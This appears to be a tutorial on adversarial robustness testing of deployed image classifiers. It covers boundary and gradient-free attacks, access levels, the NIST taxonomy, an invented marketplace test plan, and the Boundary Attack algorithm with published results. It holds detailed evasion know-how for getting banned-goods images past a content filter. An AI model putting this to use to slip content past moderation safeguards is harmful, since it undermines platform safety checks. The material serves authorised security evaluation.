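# Testing deployed classifiers with boundary attacks and gradient-free perturbation attacks

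## What these attacks are and what access they need

A gradient-free perturbation attack tests a machine-learning classifier without access to its gradients, the internal derivatives that would show which alterations matter most. The tester slightly alters an input that the classifier labels correctly, submits it and checks the answer, then tries other alterations until the answer changes or the tries run out. A boundary attack uses only the classifier's final answer and searches along the border where that answer changes. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first such attack that worked on large image classifiers, and tried it on two commercial services, one for recognising brands and one for recognising celebrities.

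### Classifiers, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function from an input to a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, which takes m numbers and returns one of k classes. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so m is 150,528. Most classifiers compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. Many also rescale the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A photograph that scores 0.71 for "tiger cat" and 0.20 for "lynx" is labelled "tiger cat". With only two classes, as in a spam filter, the classifier can compare a single score with a threshold.

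The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one answer to another. At these inputs, the two highest scores are equal or, if the classifier produces only one score, that score equals the threshold. A small change to an input near the boundary may change its label, while a change of the same size far from the boundary shifts only the scores.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier's label changes although the correct label does not. Brendel and colleagues give the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network, which might correctly classify an image of a tiger cat but label it a bus after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. If the change really turned the cat into a bus, the new label would be correct and the image would not be an adversarial example.

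*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial attacks on classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool a linear filter while leaving the message readable. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based method that year. Theorists are still studying the problem, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

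An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and targeted if they want a particular one. For a two-class detector, the two are the same. Some security papers use the words differently. Biggio and Roli reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users, and call an error "specific" when the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

### Measuring the size of a change

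The perturbation r is the difference between the altered input and the original input x. Its ℓ2 length is the straight-line distance between them, √(r₁² + … + rₘ²). Its ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any single value, max |rᵢ|. Szegedy and colleagues defined the targeted attack as finding the r with the smallest ℓ2 length such that the classifier gives x + r the chosen label and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they used gradients to approximate the answer.

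Papers often state a limit in one distance, and a tester may need it in the other. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows eight steps up or down in every value. If all 150,528 values of a 224×224×3 image move by the full amount, the ℓ2 length is

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 387.98 × 0.03137 ≈ 12.2.

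Changing each of m values by ε gives an ℓ2 length of ε√m, the longest possible within an ℓ∞ limit of ε. This maximum grows with image size. For a 32×32×3 image, which has 3,072 values, the same 8/255 limit allows an ℓ2 length of only about 1.74.

Keeping a perturbation within the ℓ2 limit of 12.2 does not guarantee that it meets the original ℓ∞ limit. An attacker could stay within 12.2 by changing just 148 values from 0 to 1 and leaving the other 150,380 untouched. The ℓ∞ length would then be 1, about thirty-two times the original limit. A result under one distance therefore cannot simply be used as a result under the other.

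Some papers also average over the m values in an image, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing figures. Szegedy and colleagues divide the ℓ2 length by √m, while Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared ℓ2 length divided by m. For images of handwritten digits with 784 values each, a distortion of 0.058 by the first measure is an ℓ2 length of 0.058 × 28, or about 1.6.

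### Why direction matters more than size

The 0.058 figure is the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed to make a small network mislabel every image in its training set. The network was good by ordinary standards, with an error of 1.64% on fresh digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

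A linear classifier shows where the difference comes from. Suppose it multiplies each of 150,528 values by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and sums the results. An attacker who knows the signs can raise every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lower every value with a negative weight by the same amount. These tiny contributions all add in the same direction, so the score moves by 0.001 × 150,528 × 8/255, or about 4.7. If the attacker instead picks up or down at random for each value, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.012. The first change is larger by a factor of √m, where m is the number of values, or about 388 here.

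Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a sketch of what happens inside them. Still, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, although researchers often blamed deep networks in particular. Access to a classifier is therefore useful to an attacker mainly for what it reveals about the direction in which to change an input.

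### Levels of access

| Access | What the attacker gets from the target | Place in the NIST taxonomy of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The whole model: weights, scores and gradients | White-box evasion |
| Score-based | Confidence scores for each query | Black-box evasion, score-based |
| Label-only | The final label for each query | Black-box evasion, decision-based |
| Transfer | Possibly nothing until the final try | Transferability, under its own heading |

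A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's error grows as each input value rises. One calculation gives the direction in which to change each of the 150,528 values. Biggio and Roli treat white-box access as the setting for worst-case evaluation.

A score-based attacker has to work with queries. In each query, the attacker sends one input to the classifier and gets an answer back. If a small change to the input lowers the score for "tiger cat" from 0.71 to 0.69, the attacker knows the change helped, even though the label stayed the same. With enough of these comparisons, the attacker can estimate the gradient.

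In the same situation, a label-only attacker receives "tiger cat" twice and learns very little. The label changes only at the decision boundary, so a small change to the input makes a visible difference only there. Against a two-class detector, each query yields at most one bit of information. The Boundary Attack therefore starts from an input that is already misclassified and moves along the boundary towards the original. A cruder label-only attack moves from the original in a random direction until the label flips. Brendel and colleagues note that this produces changes orders of magnitude larger than those of typical attacks with more information, as the linear arithmetic would suggest. Papers also call label-only attacks "decision-based" or "hard-label". The term "gradient-free" covers both score-based and label-only attacks, because even an attacker who estimates a gradient from the answers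 is not given one.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and then tries the resulting examples on the real target. Some versions first query the target for labels or scores to train the substitute, while others do not query it until the final step. The method depends on different models making the same mistakes, and how often they do varies widely. Among the six models for classifying digits that Szegedy and colleagues compared, examples made for one model fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time. The highest figure was for two linear models that differed only in a training setting. Brendel and colleagues cite work in which examples built on several substitutes at once had a 100% success rate in certain scenarios, but also a defence that withstood nearly every transfer attack in a 2017 competition. A failed transfer attack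 is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust, since the substitute may have been a poor match.

An attacker's access is separate from their background knowledge. Biggio and Roli divide that knowledge into four components: the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. They object to the claim that a "black-box" attacker has none of these. Anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. In their malware example, an attacker who doesn't know that the detector monitors how a program behaves when it runs might add code that never runs, which has no effect on the verdict however many queries the attacker makes. A test report that says only "black-box" therefore omits what the tester knew about the system beforehand, which readers need.

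### The NIST taxonomy and its 2026 draft

The standard reference for these categories is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Perturbation attacks on a deployed classifier are "evasion" attacks, which take place after training. The attacker's goal is what the taxonomy calls an integrity violation, in which the system produces the predictions the attacker wants. The attacker needs control over the test inputs and, for black-box attacks, query access.

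The taxonomy has three levels of attacker knowledge. White-box attackers know the system fully, black-box attackers know little or nothing about it, and gray-box attackers know part of it, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box evasion attacks are further divided into score-based and decision-based attacks. A tester who knows the architecture but receives only labels has gray-box knowledge and label-only access, and should state both.

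On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced an initial public draft of a successor to the earlier edition, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf, and adds an index of these attacks. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to an executive order on the terms agencies use.

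Little seems to have changed for perturbation attacks. The announcement describes the same hierarchy of learning methods, life cycle stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, and mentions no change to evasion or to the levels of access. The draft by Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin (2026), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, still lists evasion among its keywords. But an announcement is weak evidence about the taxonomy's more detailed definitions, and NIST may revise the draft after the comment period. The March 2025 edition is the better source for anyone who needs a stable category to cite.

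### Why an evaluator would do without gradients

Outside evaluators often have to use label-only attacks, because the classifier is usually a service that accepts an input and returns only a verdict. Brendel and colleagues argue that real applications rarely expose confidence scores. A label-only test also matches the access an ordinary user with bad intentions would have.

Even a developer with the full model may have no usable gradient for the deployed system. A gradient exists only where the output varies smoothly with the input, and a deployed pipeline may include steps that break this smoothness, such as rounding numbers, checking a blocklist or comparing a score with a threshold. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that combines several models and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. The developer could compute gradients for some of those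 models, but they might not show how the whole system behaves. A gradient-free attack can test the whole system because it needs only the final verdict.

The remaining reason is that gradients can mislead. Some defences cause gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making its answers more robust. A white-box attack then fails, so the model looks safe. Brendel and colleagues showed that the Boundary Attack could break one such defence, defensive distillation. Score-based attacks avoid the problem only partly, because their gradient estimates are also unreliable when a model's scores barely change around each input or vary at random.

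Gradient-free attacks don't replace white-box ones where both are possible. Because they work only from the classifier's outputs, they need many queries, although Vassilev and colleagues say recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. They also may not resemble what attackers do today. Researchers who examined 4,600 webpages that the phishing detector had marked as uncertain identified 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. An evaluator who wants to know what gets past a filter now should try those as well.

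## Deciding what to test and what counts as success

Almost any classifier fails a boundary attack if the tester allows large enough changes to the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that with no limit on those changes, every attack should reach 100% success, if only by turning the input into a real example of another class. A success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works, therefore means little unless the test conditions are reported with it. A tester who sets those conditions after seeing the results can get almost any success rate.

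Carlini and colleagues wrote the standard guidance on these choices, though for white-box tests of defences. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and say that some of that guidance also applies without access to the model, including the advice to define the attacker precisely and to run attacks until they stop improving.

In an invented example, an online marketplace uses a classifier to flag photographs of banned goods. An evaluator has 1,000 such photographs, and the classifier flags 960 of them before any alteration. The evaluator sees only whether the classifier flags a photograph, may change each colour value by at most 8/255, and may make up to 5,000 queries per photograph.

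### Which attacker to imitate

The choice depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to find rare failures should give the attacker every available advantage, including the weights. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attack searches for one. The marketplace only needs to know what a dishonest seller could get past the filter.

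*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attacker receives a randomly chosen input and must make changes that nobody could detect. Others can make obvious changes as long as they preserve the content. For example, someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop it oddly because viewers will put up with that. Someone who wants to get any objectionable image onto a social network has more freedom still, because they can pick or create whichever image works. The marketplace seller is close to this last case, since they have to show the goods but can retake the photograph as often as they like. A perturbation test is much more restrictive, because it fixes the photograph and allows only slight changes.

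The tester also has to decide what to assume about the attacker's knowledge and access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends specifying whether the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and any randomness in the model's answers, as well as whether the attacker can query the model and what those queries return. It recommends assuming that the attacker knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. Carlini and colleagues justify this kind of assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public.

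In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) think such assumptions have made many published attacks implausible. They examine an attack on a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has full access to the detector's internals. In practice, they would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the detector altogether.

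For a developer choosing between defences, it is safer to assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system. An evaluator who wants to know what an ordinary seller can do should assume only an ordinary seller's knowledge and record what that includes, because the result won't apply to a former employee, who may know more.

### Labels or scores

If the service shows confidence scores to its users, an attacker can see them too, so the test should use them. If only the developer can see the scores, the test can be run with or without them.

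Attacks need far fewer queries when they can use the classifier's scores. Suya and colleagues report that attacks with the full set of scores can find many untargeted adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries each, so a developer looking for weak spots may prefer them. Testing with labels alone matches the access an outsider has. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), who introduced a faster label-only attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, call this the most practical setting to study.

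A tester who sees only the top label and its score should also run a label-only attack. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks in this setting, with a limit of 100,000 queries, and their own improved attack usually did worse than a label-only one. Marketplace sellers learn only whether the filter flagged their photograph, so the evaluator uses only labels.

### The model or the whole pipeline

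A marketplace may resize a seller's photograph, compress it again, run several models and watch the account for odd behaviour before reaching a verdict. Testing the model alone is quicker and easier to repeat, and it shows where a weakness lies, but testing the whole pipeline shows whether an attacker could exploit that weakness in practice. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defence.

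Testing a model without the service's monitoring can greatly overstate how often an attack would succeed against the service. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a small image classifier 100 times with Square Attack, a score-based method, and succeeded every time. After they added Blacklight, a monitor that raises an alert when recent queries are too similar, the attack succeeded before an alert in only 24 of 100 attempts. They also found that an attacker willing to use more queries could succeed more often.

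If the developer cooperates, an evaluator can get both figures from one run by having the monitor log its alerts without blocking the account, as the marketplace test does.

### Live service, replica and permission

A replica is a copy of the system that runs apart from real users. The tester can send it millions of queries without slowing anyone's uploads, and can repeat the test later on the same version. But replicas become outdated when someone updates a threshold or a blocklist on the live service and forgets to update the copy, and the test results then apply to a system that nobody uses. If a good replica exists, a sensible compromise is to search on the replica and send only the successful images to the live service. The marketplace has no replica, so its evaluator tests the live service.

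To the operator, such a test looks like an attack. Chen and colleagues note that a service may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. The service's terms of use may also forbid automated queries or attempts to bypass its filters, and in some countries a tester without permission could face legal trouble. The evaluator should therefore get written permission from someone with the authority to give it. The permission should specify the accounts, dates, systems and maximum number of queries. If the marketplace rents its classifier or servers from another company, that company's terms also apply, and the marketplace can't waive them.

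The permission should also cover where the images go. The filter will flag many of the test photographs, and if flagged photographs normally go to human moderators, the test could overwhelm them. Buyers must not see the photographs that pass. A test account whose uploads stay out of the moderation queue and off the public site solves both problems.

### What counts as a wrong answer

The adversarial criterion defines which classifier outputs count as failures. An untargeted criterion accepts any wrong label, while a targeted one requires a chosen label. Brendel and colleagues also list a top-k criterion, which requires the correct label to drop out of the classifier's k highest-ranked answers, and a threshold criterion, which requires a score to cross a stated value.

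Chen and colleagues write the untargeted and targeted criteria as a single number. Let F_c(x′) be the classifier's score for class c on the altered input x′, and let c* be its label for the original. For an untargeted attack,

S(x′) = max F_c(x′) over all c ≠ c*, minus F_c*(x′),

and the attack succeeds when S(x′) is above zero. An image that scores 0.71 for "tiger cat" and 0.20 for "lynx", its nearest rival, has S = 0.20 − 0.71 = −0.51. For a targeted attack, S is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the others. If the image now scores 0.47 for "lynx" and 0.44 for "tiger cat", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but one aiming for "bus" has not. A label-only tester never sees S itself, only whether it is above zero.

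The best criterion matches the harm. If the marketplace's classifier had separate classes for weapons and drugs, getting it to label a knife as a drug would satisfy "any wrong label", but the listing would stay blocked. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. A top-k criterion suits a service that acts on any of its first few labels, and a threshold suits one that acts on a score. For the marketplace, a failure is a photograph of banned goods that the filter doesn't flag. Harmless photographs that it flags by mistake need a separate test.

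### Which photographs to attack

The evaluator attacks only the 960 photographs that the classifier catches when they are unaltered. The other 40 already meet the success criterion. If they counted as successes, an attack that never worked would still score 40/1,000, or 4%, and it would score higher against a classifier that missed more unaltered photographs.

Leaving out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong also avoids a conflict between two definitions of success. Chen and colleagues define success as a change from the classifier's original answer, while Suya and colleagues define it as a departure from the correct one. The definitions agree when the original answer is correct, but when it is wrong, an alteration that corrects it counts as a success only under the first. Papers differ on whether they require a correct original answer, as Carlini and colleagues warn, so a report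 should state its rule. It should also give the accuracy on unaltered inputs, here 96%, because the 40 misclassified inputs matter to the marketplace even though they aren't evidence about the attack.

How the evaluator collects the 1,000 photographs matters as much as the number. If they all came from listings the classifier had blocked, it would catch nearly all of them because it had already done so once. Listings that moderators or buyers reported are a better source, though they leave out banned goods that nobody noticed. Photographs from the classifier's training data would also make it look more accurate than it is. Since the classifier may be good at spotting guns and bad at spotting ivory, the sample should contain the various banned goods in roughly the proportions that sellers upload them.

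Testing more photographs gives a more precise rate but takes more queries. Brendel and colleagues used 1,000 images from each of two datasets of small images, but only 250 from ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

### How large a change to allow

A perturbed input is an adversarial example only if its correct answer hasn't changed. Nobody can ask a person to check every query, so testers use a perturbation limit, ε, as a proxy. If ε is too large, the test counts it as an error when the classifier changes its answer about an image that really has changed. In the extreme case described by Carlini and colleagues, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. If ε is too small, the test leaves out changes that a real attacker would make. The tester can justify a value of ε by what people notice or by what the application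 tolerates.

People looking for changes of 8/255 in an image can often see them, although many papers use this value and some describe such changes as imperceptible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds at 224×224 pixels and asked whether each had been altered. People rarely spotted the smallest changes, but they identified most altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples first and knew to look for changes, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice less.

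*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured changes within the same 8/255 limit using LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people and scores identical images zero. Its altered images averaged 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG. Changes within this limit are thus small but sometimes visible.

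A perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see in very small images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a classifier of 32×32 images at this limit and estimated that about 10% of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels. Their human study was small, and attacks on unusually robust models like the one they used tend to produce images that also fool people. Even so, a limit that preserves the labels of large photographs may be too loose for thumbnails.

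It is often better to base the limit on what the application tolerates. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers needed undetectable changes and found no compelling case. They also object that ℓp distances, such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞, are poor measures of what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of these distances. For other kinds of input, the limit may not be a distance. For example, an altered malicious program only has to keep working.

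Marketplace buyers never see the original photograph and would probably tolerate some grain, so the evaluator could defend a limit well above 8/255. But the lower limit keeps the goods recognisable and makes the result easier to compare with published ones. It also makes failures more informative. Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although one that withstands them may still fail. A person checks that each successful image still shows the banned goods, to guard against the problem that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

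The evaluator should measure the change in the file the service receives. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examined an attack that had reportedly cut a defence's accuracy to almost zero, and found that the attack had used changes well above the stated limit. When changes were kept within 8/255, the defence's accuracy stayed above 20% in preliminary results.

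### The query budget and when to stop

The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attack may make on one input. Carlini and colleagues say that it is not unusual for black-box attacks to need over 100,000. Recent methods typically need far fewer, so a budget of 5,000 is usually more than enough. With that budget, the marketplace must allow for up to 960 × 5,000 = 4.8 million queries, plus 1,000 to check the unaltered photographs.

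Eykholt and colleagues criticise the convention that a tester should never artificially limit an attacker's effort. For a deployed service, whether a limit makes sense depends on the kind of effort. The operator can't stop attackers from computing as much as they like on their own machines, but can charge for queries, cap them or monitor them. A query limit is therefore realistic if it reflects how many queries the imitated attacker could send.

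To find out whether the budget is limiting the attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether more attacks succeed. The evaluator can do this for 50 of the photographs, using up to 250,000 extra queries. If the success rate rises, the original figure still holds for attackers with 5,000 queries, but an attacker who makes more queries could succeed more often.

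Because the Boundary Attack starts from an image that already gets the wrong answer, meeting the adversarial criterion isn't enough to stop. The attack on a photograph x succeeds only if, at some query j ≤ 5,000, the filter doesn't flag the submitted image xⱼ and

max |xⱼ − x| ≤ 8/255,

taken over all the values in the image. The evaluator could carry on after that to find an even smaller change, which would show how the success rate varies below 8/255. Stopping at the first success saves queries and still provides the rates for larger limits, as long as the evaluator records the distance at every step. If the budget runs out first, the attack has failed on that photograph.

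Some services give different answers for the same image, so the evaluator sends each successful image once more and counts the success only if the image succeeds again. The query budget includes this repeat and any queries used to find a starting image. If the service goes down or changes version partway through, the evaluator stops the whole test and reruns the unfinished photographs rather than counting them as failed attacks.

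### The marketplace test plan

| Choice | Invented marketplace test |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A seller with an ordinary account and no inside knowledge |
| Access | Label only: flagged or not flagged |
| System | The whole live pipeline, with monitoring that logs but doesn't block |
| Permission | Written, for one test account whose uploads stay hidden from buyers and moderators |
| Criterion | The filter doesn't flag the image, and a person still recognises the banned goods |
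| Limit | ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, measured in the submitted file |
| Budget | 5,000 queries per photograph |
| Sample | 1,000 photographs of banned goods; attack the 960 that the filter catches unaltered |
| Stopping rule | First success that passes again when resent, or the end of the budget |

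## How the Boundary Attack works

The Boundary Attack uses only the classifier's labels, so in the marketplace test it would start from an image that the filter already passes, even if that image looks very different from the original. It would then gradually make the image more similar to the original, checking that the filter still passes it.

### Finding a starting image

Brendel and colleagues start an untargeted attack from an image of random values between 0 and 255, and draw new values if the classifier gives it the original label. They start a targeted attack from any image that the classifier puts in the chosen class. In one example, they began with a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the classifier still labelled the image "Dalmatian".

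The classifier usually handles the starting image correctly, since a filter shouldn't flag random static. The image can reveal a weakness in the filter only after the attack has brought it close to the original.

Foolbox, the software library that includes the attack's reference implementation, starts closer to the original image by default. It mixes increasing amounts of random noise into the original until the label changes, trying up to 1,000 noise images and 1,000 mixing steps.

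### One move

Call the original image o, the current image p, and the ℓ2 distance between them d. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution for every value in the image, and rescale these numbers so that the noise has an ℓ2 length of δ × d.
2. Add the noise to p, then pull the result back to distance d from o. The image has now moved sideways, along a sphere centred on the original.
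3. Move the image towards o by ε × d.
4. Query the classifier. If the answer still meets the criterion, the new image replaces p. If not, p stays where it was.

The attack also clips values to the range from 0 to 255. The ε in step 3 is a step size, unrelated to the perturbation limit ε (8/255 for the marketplace).

The code in ARES, another library of attacks, shows how to stay on the sphere. It first removes any part of the noise that points towards or away from the original. If η is the remaining noise, rescaled to length δ × d, the new image is

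o + (1 − ε) × (p − o + η) / √(1 + δ²).

Since η is perpendicular to p − o, their sum has length d√(1 + δ²) by Pythagoras' theorem. Dividing the sum by √(1 + δ²) restores its length to d, and multiplying by 1 − ε then shortens it to (1 − ε)d.

The sideways move is necessary because the image soon reaches the boundary. If the boundary is flat, any step directly towards the original then crosses to the side with the correct answer, so the attack has to find another part of the boundary that is closer to the original.

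### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input has only two values, x and y. The original is (0, 0), and the classifier gives the wrong answer wherever x ≥ 3. The boundary is the vertical line x = 3, and its closest point to the original is (3, 0), at distance 3. The attack starts at (6, 8), which is 10 from the original, with an inward step of 10% and a δ of about 0.29.

| Current point | Distance | After the sideways move | After the inward step | Outcome |
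|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | (8, 6) | (7.2, 5.4) | Kept, distance now 9 |
| (3.2, 2.4) | 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | Not tried | Rejected, because 2.4 < 3 |
| (3.2, 2.4) | 4 | (3.74, 1.41) | (3.37, 1.27) | Kept, distance now 3.6 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | (2.88, 0.84) or (2.88, −0.84) | Not tried | Rejected |

In two dimensions there are only two sideways moves of a given size, one each way round the circle. From (6, 8) both succeed, since the other move leads to (3.52, 9.36) and then inwards to (3.17, 8.42). From (3.2, 2.4) only one does. From (3, 0), the closest misclassified point, neither succeeds, however small the move, because every other point on that circle has x < 3.

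The attack has no access to this geometry, so after the rejection at (2.4, 3.2) it draws new noise and may try the same bad direction again.

### Adjusting the two step sizes

If δ is too large, nearly every move fails, and if it is too small, the attack wastes queries on tiny moves. Brendel and colleagues adjust δ by testing the sideways move on its own, before the inward step. Close to a boundary that is nearly flat on the scale of the move, about half of random sideways moves should still produce the wrong answer. The attack reduces δ if the share is much lower than half and increases it if the share is close to half or higher. They took the idea from trust-region methods, which limit each step of an optimisation to the area where a simple approximation still holds.

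If the sideways move passes, the attack adds the inward step and queries again. Brendel and colleagues suggest reducing ε when the complete move's success rate falls below a threshold, such as 25%. ARES raises the step sizes when more than 50% of moves succeed and lowers them when fewer than 20% do. Foolbox starts with both δ and ε at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5. It stops after 25,000 steps, or earlier if ε falls below 0.0000001, since by then the attack is making almost no progress.

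One step in the software can use many queries. If the attack tests every sideways move separately and half of them pass, each try takes 1.5 queries on average. If a quarter of the tries succeed, each successful move then takes six queries on average. An older version of the code, described in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, ran 5,000 iterations by default with up to 25 tries in each, for a maximum of 125,000 tries. An evaluator with a budget of 5,000 queries should therefore count the queries sent rather than rely on the software's step setting.

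### The original experiments

Label-only attacks are older than the Boundary Attack, although *GuidedRay*, a 2026 paper, credits it with introducing the label-only setting. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, trace the idea to research on digital watermarks, invisible marks hidden in images. From 1997 onwards, researchers in that field repeatedly queried watermark detectors to find versions of an image in which the mark was no longer detected, and one of their later methods also used random directions. Brendel and colleagues cite earlier label-only attacks on simple classifiers too.

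The tests of the Boundary Attack used 1,000 small images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), and 250 photographs from ImageNet. They targeted one network each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. Gradient-based attacks on the same networks provided a comparison. DeepFool treats the classifier as approximately linear, steps towards the nearest boundary, and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses a more elaborate optimisation to search for a small perturbation.

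The results below are median squared ℓ2 distances divided by the number of values in the image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Smaller values are better for the attacker.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
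| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

In untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner on four of the five networks and smaller ones than DeepFool on two. It did worst on MNIST, where the squared distance was 1.64 times the best result, so the perturbation was about 28% longer. In targeted attacks, its perturbations were longer than Carlini-Wagner's on all three networks tested, by at most 32%. This was a strong result for an attack that uses only labels, but Brendel and colleagues left Carlini-Wagner at its default settings, and a white-box attacker who tuned it might have found smaller perturbations.

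A test that submits ordinary image files is unlikely to reach distances as small as those on ImageNet. For VGG-19, the median distance corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.14 of one step on the 0–255 scale. Ordinary image files store pixel values in whole steps, so saving the image would erase or enlarge most of the changes. Brendel and colleagues needed much larger changes for most images on the two commercial services, both run by Clarifai.

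Brendel and colleagues tested whether the starting point matters by attacking one image ten times. Five runs ended at a squared distance of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ from the original image, and the other five ended at a different point, about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ away in squared distance. The larger perturbation was therefore roughly 50% longer than the smaller one. They call the attack very stable, which is fair given that it starts from random static. But if the perturbation limit fell between those two distances, the attack would succeed in some runs and fail in others, so a tester with queries to spare should try more than one starting point.

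The attack needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image, averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, and each forward pass is one query. DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, which compute gradients. Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 of each. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote. At that rate, 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours for one image, and the marketplace's 960 photographs would take well over a year.

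### Why progress is fast at first and slow later

Most testers don't need to run the attack until it converges. Brendel and colleagues show one untargeted run in which the perturbation became small long before that point. The last column of the table below gives their mean squared errors as root-mean-square changes, a kind of average that gives large changes more weight.

| Queries | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square change, in steps of 0–255 |
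|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 95 |
| 454 | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 34 |
| 1,828 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 |
| 4,513 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 |
| 42,213 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.63 |
| 200,667 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 |

In the first 1,828 queries the perturbation became 16 times shorter. Making it another 22 times shorter took almost 199,000 more.

A similar run in the marketplace test would come close to the limit within 5,000 queries but might not succeed, because the limit is on the ℓ∞ length and the Boundary Attack reduces the ℓ2 length. If a root-mean-square change of 2.7 steps were spread like Gaussian noise over the 150,528 values of a photograph, the largest change would be about 12 steps. Chen and colleagues list the restriction to ℓ2 among the attack's limitations.

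The attack moves quickly at first partly because each inward step is a share of the remaining distance to the original image. A 1% step is long when the image is far away and short when it is near. With this effect alone, the distance would still fall by the same percentage with each successful move. The attack slows further because of the boundary's geometry, which Maho and colleagues work out for a flat boundary.

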